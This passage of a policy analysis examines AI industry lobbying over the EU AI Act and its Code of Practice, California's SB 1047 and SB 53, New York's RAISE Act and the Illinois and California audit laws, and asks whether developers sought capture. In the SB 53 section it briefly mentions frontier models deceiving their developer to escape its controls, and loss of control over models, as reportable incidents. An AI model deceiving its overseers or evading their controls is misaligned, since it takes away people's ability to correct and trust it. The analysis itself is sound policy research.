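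For the MEP figure, the group used Parliament records that the transparency project Parltrack collected on October 12, 2023, two months before the final deal. It counted a meeting if the description mentioned AI or a similar term, then sorted the lobbyists using public information. The group's March 2024 article gives a lower Commission figure for 2023, 78 percent, and doesn't explain the difference.

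The counts miss many contacts. Schyns notes that only the MEPs responsible for a bill had to report their meetings, and that their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not. The counts also cover every part of the AI Act and combine companies with different interests. Siemens and Bosch, for example, were among the most frequent visitors to MEPs before 2023. A manufacturer that builds AI into its machines might prefer that the model's developer bear more of the legal duties, the opposite of what Google wanted.

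The largest gap in the records is in the Council. Its diplomats don't have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and many member states have no register that would let outsiders trace such contacts. The figures therefore don't cover lobbying of the national governments, where the late resistance to the rules was strongest.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them, so most of the detail that matters to a developer is in the Code. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that 13 independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 participants. Drafting started in September 2024.

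Companies that develop models had better access than other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that these companies had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Other participants mostly attended large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

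Google disagreed and complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Drafters also have a good reason to speak to the companies whose models they are writing about. It is harder to justify showing the latest text only to a few leading American companies, as the Commission did near the end, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year.

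The change that most clearly matches a lobbying request concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The copyright chapter also became weaker, with a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets from other parties reduced to a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them. Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier measures would make them prove their own compliance.

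These changes matter more to some critics than to others. Corporate Europe Observatory judges the Code mainly by how well it protects fundamental rights and copyright. The drafts kept risks such as nuclear weapons and loss of human oversight in the mandatory category. A pause advocate who worries mostly about those risks could agree that companies weakened the Code but think they left its most important part intact.

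*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaigners also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest among the consultants who supported the drafting. The lead contractor, Wavestone, had been helping French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product, and the other two contractors also had ties to model developers. People involved in the process said the consultants organized meetings and summarized comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic.

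When the groups published their investigation, the Commission had not replied to their questions. Its public statements were aimed mainly at critics from industry. After complaints from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the final text, published on July 10, 2025, describes itself as guidance that adds no new obligations. This is a fair legal answer to companies that feared the Code would go beyond the Act, but it doesn't address the complaint that the drafters had weakened the Code at the companies' request.

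A voluntary code also gives companies leverage, because they can threaten not to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that officials gave such threats too much weight by treating signatures from large companies as the measure of success. They point out that the Commission could have adopted a stricter Code without the signatures, and that companies that refused would still have had to obey the Act.

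Most of the large developers eventually signed the code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral announced that they would, and MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that the German start-up did too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, complained in its statement *AI Act* (2025) that even the final version imposed "a disproportionate burden".

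A company that signed the Code was willing to accept it, but had not necessarily asked for strict rules. Google signed after lobbying to weaken it. Anthropic was reportedly among the companies invited to the developers' workshops, but the campaign groups' investigation quotes no lobby paper from it, so its public support can't be compared with its private requests in the same way.

### The 2026 omnibus law

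Businesses also tried to delay the whole Act. BeBeez reported that dozens of European start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, asked the EU in July 2025 to pause enforcement. The US government had already pressed for a pause and sent the Commission a letter criticizing the Code, which Kroet (2025) also describes in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The Commission said at the time that it would not delay the Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

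The European Commission partly changed its position in November 2025, when it proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They took effect on July 27, 2026, just before the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply on August 2. Those rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws move back a year, to August 2, 2028.

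The omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. It also left the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption unchanged. The law gives the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, and since August 2, 2026, as scheduled, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers, including with fines. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's main business federation, sets out the obligations and powers that took effect on that date.

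The original Act does give established developers one small advantage. According to the European Commission, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, whereas newer models must comply from the start. This resembles the grandfather clauses in Stigler's theory, but it helps little because companies replace their best models every few months.

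The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports the claim by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the omnibus is largely the result of lobbying by large technology companies. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the groups' estimate that digital companies' spending on EU lobbying, on all subjects, rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The European Commission instead says that its consultations revealed practical problems that could jeopardize the Act's application. The omnibus doesn't look like the work of the leading AI developers alone, since the rules aimed most directly at them were the ones that took effect on time.

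### Which form of capture fits the record

The table compares the main requests with what happened and with their likely effect on smaller developers.

| Request | Who made it | Result | Effect on smaller developers if granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default (2022) | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Granted | Lighter duties for those that train models, more responsibility for those that adapt them |
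| Delete the disclosure of copyrighted training data (2023) | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused; the Act requires a summary of training content | Lighter duties |
| Cover only the most capable models (2023) | Microsoft | Partly granted; other models have fewer duties | No duties for most |
| Reject the top tier (2023) | Google | Refused | Little, because few would reach it |
| Replace legal duties with codes of conduct (2023) | France, Germany and Italy | Mostly refused | Lighter duties |
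| Make the assessment of large-scale discrimination optional (2025) | Google, Microsoft | Granted in the third draft of the Code | Little, because few would reach the top tier |
| Pause enforcement of the Act (2025) | European start-ups and the US government | High-risk rules delayed, general-purpose rules not | More time to comply |

Almost all of these requests were for weaker duties, which counts against the form of capture in which incumbents seek stricter rules to keep out competitors. The American incumbents often asked for the same things as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and Microsoft proposed exempting less capable models altogether.

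The first request gives the open-source critics some support. By keeping general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, the large developers left more of the legal responsibility with the companies, many of them small, that adapt their models. This raises costs for the developers' customers rather than their direct competitors, so it is not the kind of barrier that open-source advocates usually describe. The request is also close to Jeremy Howard's own proposal to regulate use rather than development.

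The record fits the pause advocates' account better. But the final law still imposes obligations on the companies. Each version of the Act from 2021 to June 2023 required more of model developers than the one before, and the final text reversed part of that increase. Peltzman's model predicts a compromise like this even without capture.

The records can't show how much of the weakening the companies caused. France and Germany wanted AI industries of their own and might have resisted the Parliament's rules without lobbying from Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The Code's drafters worked under a Commission that had made competitiveness a priority, a political setting that the European Parliament's research service describes as difficult for the Code (EPRS, 2025). The American government was also pressing for lighter rules. Any of these pressures could have produced the same changes, and they probably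 reinforced each other.

Campaigners request papers from large technology companies and look for wording that later appeared in the law, so they are more likely to notice successful lobbying than failed lobbying. Advocates of stricter rules lobbied too. KIRA, a German center for AI risks, states in the Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2024) that it worked to bring general-purpose AI into the Act, which now covers such AI. Few people would conclude from this alone that KIRA caused the change, and a match between the law and one of Google's letters deserves the same caution. Minutes of the Council's discussions in late 2023 would be better evidence, because they could show which governments changed position and what reasons they gave.

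## Letters and amendments on California's SB 1047

The lobbying over SB 1047 is easier to trace than the lobbying in Brussels because most of the important letters and the bill's successive drafts are public. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22, 2024 alone. Anyone can therefore compare the companies' requests with the legislature's changes, often clause by clause.

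### The bill in February 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

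Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. Examples included helping someone use a biological weapon to cause mass casualties, or doing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could exclude that possibility would make a "positive safety determination" and certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and most of the other duties would not apply.

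Other developers could still train their models, but they had to protect them from theft and be able to shut them down completely. They also needed a written safety and security protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability, or that safeguards would prevent the worst harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not begin training.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the companies' yearly certifications and issue guidance they had to follow. Cloud computing companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill was probably not meant only to protect incumbents, because it also proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly to give start-ups and academic researchers an alternative to the large cloud companies.

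### Objections from industry, open-source groups and academics

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill from March. CalChamber (2024) told senators that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source providers (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024).

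More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. The letter claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Wiener disputed this, because the perjury clause would punish only developers who lied to the state about a model's design or testing.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a much more detailed letter on August 2. The firm, whose funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that start-ups would have to pay outside lawyers for work that large companies could give to in-house lawyers. Some of its figures do not support its claims. It objected that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but the threshold in the final text is $100 million spent on computing power for a single model, and a company can raise that much without spending it this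 way. It also found three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but they had passed that figure in their original training, and the threshold applied only to computation used to fine-tune a covered model. The count therefore does not show how many start-ups the clause would affect.

Andreessen Horowitz's objection to the shutdown duty was stronger. Wiener had said that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm replied that the draft set this limit for modified copies but not for the original model. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* had raised the same problem with an earlier draft.

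Not all the critics were companies. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect open-source developers. EleutherAI is a nonprofit, and Mozilla is owned by one. Andrew Ng also raised concerns, according to Mozilla. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

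Academics disagreed about the bill, and those who opposed it were not always independent of industry. The Markup reports that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. Li and Hinton had both worked for Google. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who predicted that the bill would let foreign open models overtake American ones, had co-founded the AI company Databricks.

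### Anthropic's July proposal

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was to consider the bill next. The company did not support the bill as written but promised to support it if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed changes.

Anthropic wanted the state to rely mainly on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not decide what the protocol contained. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that regulators could easily require the wrong precautions because the science was so new. Its own policy had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product.

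Anthropic's proposal, like Jeremy Howard's reliance on liability, deters little once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Anthropic itself wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

Two of its minor requests would have helped smaller developers, which bears on the accusation that it wanted to burden smaller rivals. It suggested letting a state agency raise the threshold for covered models, so that the law would apply to fewer models over time. It also proposed that a company fine-tuning someone else's model should become responsible for the result only after spending $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

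### What the legislature changed

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August, and both houses had passed the final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), by August 29. The table compares this version with earlier drafts. The fourth column lists organizations that had requested the change or objected to the old wording, but they did not necessarily cause the change.

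| Subject | Earlier wording | Final wording | Who had asked | Whose burden it eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing cost | AI Alliance objected to the performance test | Small developers, including those that publish weights |
| Fine-tuned models | Every modified copy remained a derivative of the original | Whoever fine-tunes a covered model becomes its developer at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and more than $10 million | Anthropic proposed a cost test; Andreessen Horowitz objected that there was none | Publishers of weights and companies doing cheaper fine-tuning |
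| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a new nine-member board | Anthropic | Mainly large developers |
| Penalties before harm | Possible without actual harm | Mostly limited to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic | Mainly large developers |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz objected to the old standard | All covered developers |
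| False statements | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without a perjury clause | Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz | All covered developers |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | AI Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz | Publishers of weights |
| Prices | Uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Deleted | Anthropic | Companies that sell either one |
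| Safety protocol | Sent to the new Division | Published with redactions; Attorney General can see the full text | Anthropic | Nobody clearly, since the public would see more |

The amendments came in stages. The $100 million test was part of the June changes, before Anthropic's letter, according to the California State Assembly. Wiener said he had amended the bill after listening to the technology community, to make sure it applied only to major AI developers.

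The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" meant that a court would examine how the developer behaved, rather than whether its protocol justified confidence in the outcome. A company that ran sensible tests but missed an unexpected danger might fail the first standard and meet the second. Reasonable care was also closer to existing law. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Californians were already liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. But unlike an ordinary negligence claim, the bill let the state enforce this duty before anyone was injured.

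The $10 million cost test in the fine-tuning amendment would have made little difference at first. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, then the compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $30 million, so almost anyone who reached it would also have spent more than $10 million. The cost test would have begun to exempt companies only once computing became about three times cheaper. It would mainly have protected smaller companies from being covered by the fixed compute threshold in later years.

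The final bill also kept part of the proposed regulator. The Government Operations Agency would issue rules for auditors and adjust the compute thresholds, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The board had to include one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and no member could have a financial interest, such as shares, in a company the board regulated.

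Some changes made the bill stricter. The June amendments expanded protection for whistleblowers after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google complained that existing law mostly covered reports of illegal conduct. The legislature refused Anthropic's later requests to narrow these protections and exclude contractors. It also kept the identity checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days.

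### The August letters

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was roughly halfway between the original and its own proposal. The company said it was not certain, but that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) credits Anthropic with helping to influence the revisions. The letter was favorable but fell short of the support Anthropic had promised if it got all its changes.

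Anthropic praised the requirement that every covered developer adopt a protocol and be honest about it, noting that some competitors had no such policy and others were vague about theirs. Anthropic already had one, so the rule would have been less of a burden for it than for those competitors, which is a plausible commercial reason to support the bill. But those competitors were other companies able to spend $100 million on a model.

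OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day. It argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, that differing state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His answer is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving the Attorney General and a state board responsibility for weapons risks. But OpenAI suggested no amendment that would have won its support.

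OpenAI's preference for federal law is consistent with Sam Altman's call for a federal licensing agency the year before. But it named three congressional bills it supported, and none, as OpenAI described them, would have placed safety duties on the company. One backed the US AI Safety Institute, another expanded access to research resources, and the third funded education. Asking for federal instead of state rules can mean asking for no binding rules for several years. Anthropic made this point in its August letter, writing that Congress probably would not act in time.

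Some employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Two former OpenAI researchers also criticized the company's opposition, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass the bill.

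The amendments won over few of the organized opponents. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, still objected to compliance costs and called the catastrophic harms theoretical. CalChamber (2024) asked for a veto on September 6, complaining of unrealistic guarantees and "kill switches". In a letter also published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress from California acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems". Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the harm to open-source AI.

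### Did the final bill still favor closed models?

By August, the shutdown duty no longer covered copies of a model that other people had downloaded, which a developer could not possibly stop. A company that published its weights would only have to be able to stop the copies on its own computers. The bill's supporters also argued, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked specific, highly hazardous capabilities.

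Three of the duties that remained in the California Legislature's final text were harder for open-weight developers to meet, because they cannot update or recall published copies. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies, including ones they did not control, from causing critical harm. They also had to take reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to the model, as far as reasonably possible. They could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

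The bill limited this responsibility. It excluded harm based on information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A company that fine-tuned the model above both thresholds would become a developer with duties of its own. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative also left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. That may have been a drafting error, since the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

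This arrangement favored most start-ups because the original developer, not a company that cheaply adapted its model, carried the legal duties. Google and Microsoft had argued for nearly the opposite in Brussels. But start-ups could still lose if Meta responded to its new duties by keeping its next model closed. Meta made a version of this argument, and the risk was real, though the AI Alliance said that no openly available model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations.

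The bill also gave established developers a less obvious advantage. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models, so the leaders' current practices would help define the legal standard for everyone who caught up with them. This would discourage careless newcomers, but could also make it risky to replace an expensive precaution with a cheaper one that worked equally well.

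### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models (quoted in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

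The leading industry opponents had not asked for the bill to cover smaller models, and Andreessen Horowitz had complained that it would already reach too many small developers. If Newsom had followed his own reasoning and asked for a law that applied regardless of model size, start-ups would probably have been its most vocal critics.

The legislature's amendments had also made the bill depend more on model size. The February draft covered cheaper models that performed as well as the largest ones, and the June cost test excluded the cheaper models. The original wording would not have covered the small, specialized models that Newsom mentioned, but it would have addressed part of his objection.

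Pause advocates make a similar complaint about weak laws. Both complaints need evidence that such a law would make people relax enough to stop asking for a better one. Newsom did not show that this would happen. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, so targeting models by size does not seem to have been a decisive objection for him on its own.

Newsom's other main argument was closer to what industry wanted. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic" functions, as Engadget quoted him. Andreessen Horowitz had written that regulation normally begins when a company offers a technology to consumers, and should focus on bad outcomes. Companies had made the same case in Europe, but so had people with no obvious financial interest, including Jeremy Howard, so Newsom could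 have reached this view without industry lobbying.

After the veto, according to the California State Senate, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models.

### Testing both accusations

The letters give little support to the theory that large developers seek regulation to keep competitors out. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, and Anthropic asked for lighter duties and a threshold that could only rise. None of the four companies asked the legislature, in any known letter, to remove the exemption for cheaper models. The shutdown and derivative clauses that alarmed open-source developers were already in the February draft, and there is no sign that a closed developer had asked for them. Under Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, large developers should have joined the safety advocates in supporting strict rules, but in 2024 the advocates' allies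 were Musk, some of the companies' employees and, late and hesitantly, Anthropic.

Critics can still argue that the bill would have favored closed models regardless of what AI companies wanted. Drug companies fought laws that later protected them, and AI companies could likewise have opposed a bill that would have helped them. But this argument is about entrenchment. Whether the unequal burden was justified depends on the marginal risk of open release. The developer of a harmless model would have had to show only that it tested with reasonable care, though uncertainty about what a court would accept might still have discouraged publication.

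Rule-weakening capture fits the record better. Large developers wanted a weaker bill, the committee granted several of Anthropic's requests, and the governor then vetoed the amended bill. Anyone who thinks California needed strong safety rules can fairly call this a success for the industry. However, the amendments benefited different groups. Narrowing the shutdown duty mostly helped open-weight developers, who could not have complied with the earlier version. Wiener had already said he meant the duty to cover only models within the developer's control, so the change also improved the drafting.

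The limit on penalties before harm occurs is more plausibly a result of capture. Suppose a developer commits in a published protocol to test whether its model can help make biological weapons, then skips the tests. No one is hurt, and no attack is imminent. Under the final bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the tests but could not collect the bill's main civil penalty. A developer that expected not to be caught would have little financial reason to do the tests on time.

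Anthropic had not asked the legislature to go that far. In its July letter, it proposed keeping enforcement before harm for developers that failed to implement their own protocols. The final text was weaker than Anthropic's proposal on penalties but stronger on court orders, which could enforce the whole bill, so Anthropic's letter cannot fully explain the change. Another company may have asked for it privately, or legislators may have chosen court orders as a compromise. OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, so the public letters do not record every request.

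Emails and marked-up drafts from Wiener's office and the Appropriations Committee could show who proposed the penalty clause and why. If a developer supplied the wording and staff accepted it mainly to reduce opposition, that would be good evidence of industry influence. If it came from the Attorney General's office or from lawyers worried about vague duties, the capture explanation would be much weaker. Records of the governor's September meetings and staff memos from that month would help explain the veto, especially any that discussed model size before the companies' final appeals arrived.

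Those records would still not show whether the changes harmed the public. That depends on whether fining developers before any harm occurs makes them test more carefully or merely produce more paperwork. Anthropic believed that the state might punish companies for failing to follow bad guidance. That risk is much smaller when the state enforces a protocol the company wrote itself, so removing the penalties for broken protocols is harder to defend than removing the Frontier Model Division.

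## Positions and money in US legislation since 2025

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, it was unclear whether the large developers objected only to that bill or would fight any binding law. Three states have since passed safety laws for frontier developers, and California has added two laws on AI auditing. The same companies have had to take a position on one bill after another.

### How SB 53 shrank

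Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was much stricter in mid-2025 than when Newsom signed it. According to a California Legislature staff analysis dated September 11, 2025, legislators made the following changes "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though the state still receives confidential summaries.

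This is better evidence of industry influence than the record on SB 1047, where one has to infer a connection by comparing letters with amendments, but it doesn't show which opponent obtained which change. The opponents in the staff's lists were trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, and no frontier developer opposed the bill under its own name. Newsom may also have wanted some of the changes. Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that his office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

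The narrower definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, may be the most important change for safety. Under the final wording, the theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a company's most dangerous model were stolen, the company would have no duty under this definition to tell the state until someone was hurt. The amendment therefore removes many of the reports that incrementalists hope will lead to stronger laws.

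The lower penalty also weakens the law. For a company with $7 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's level in October 2025, $1 million is about 75 minutes of sales. The penalty applies to each violation, and a public lawsuit would embarrass a developer that advertises its caution, but the fine would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to delay a profitable release.

Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, by contrast, eased the burden on companies with revenue between those figures. It did not help the largest developers, which were far above both. Incumbents trying to burden their rivals would have wanted the lower threshold.

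Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Two provisions in the final text match requests that Anthropic had made unsuccessfully for SB 1047: a 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, and whistleblower rules that exclude contractors. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, as saying the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table".

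Other developers became friendlier to the law after it passed. Meta told KQED that it was "a positive step". OpenAI had argued for national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. It called the law "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if California implemented it correctly, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Praise for a law after the governor has signed it is weak evidence of what a company wanted, because the company can no longer change the text.

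The bill's sponsors had argued for it partly on the ground that it required so little. In a letter quoted by the California Legislature, they called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was probably good tactics after a veto, but pause advocates complain about requirements this minimal.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, this first version would have barred developers from releasing any model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The ban would have given the state a reason to intervene before a dangerous release, which a disclosure law does not provide.

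Governor Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the deal included lower penalties, a revenue threshold and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amendments are based heavily on SB 53, which does not ban releasing risky models.

The final version changed who had to comply by replacing a spending threshold with California's revenue threshold. The first version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It would have fully covered a laboratory that had spent $300 million on training but had hardly any customers yet, but the final version treats such a laboratory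 as a smaller developer. This helps newcomers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, though it is a strange result for a safety law, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that New York also passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". The center doesn't name the companies or quote a request from them, so its account is more a lead for further research than proof of capture. Capitol News Illinois reports that New York kept a one-time audit requirement, but the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds no equivalent of Illinois's annual audit in New York's law.

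OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the RAISE Act. They told the New York Times that having similar laws in two large states was good for AI policy, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois made independent audits an annual requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. California and New York had dropped the audit requirement, so its adoption in Illinois suggests that the industry cannot veto every duty it dislikes.

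In Illinois, the auditor must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report most safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

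OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that no certified auditors or agreed methods existed. A TechNet representative told legislators that, without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill still passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

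The trade groups were right that few qualified auditors existed. But companies have little reason to train as AI auditors until someone has to hire them, so waiting for the profession to develop could mean waiting indefinitely. NYU's center points out that audits don't start until 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare, and it expects the law to create the expertise.

A more serious weakness is that the auditor checks each developer against a framework the developer still writes itself. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework perfectly and still release something risky. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also warns that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit. It quotes the promise "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company keeps whether or not it consults anyone.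 The audit could even favor developers who use such wording, because precise commitments give the auditor more to find fault with.

Illinois therefore made verification stricter but left the underlying standard to the companies. The main recorded argument against the bill was that auditing was immature. Pause advocates, who fear that weak laws block stronger ones, would expect opponents to argue mainly that California's law was already sufficient.

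### California's voluntary auditors

California still doesn't require frontier developers to hire auditors. Its legislators had also removed audit requirements from bills on health care AI and companion chatbots. The two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 are meant to create competent auditors first.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets a state agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to engage one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Neither law has a size threshold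 like SB 53's, because both mainly set rules for auditors.

SB 813 changed more than any of the other bills. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in May 2025. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified product, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Large developers could have bought legal protection that smaller competitors might have struggled to afford, which would have been a fairly clear case of a safety law entrenching incumbents.

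The legislature removed the shield, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for so many industries. The final law has no commission, although some news reports on the signing still described one. The agency will consult working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

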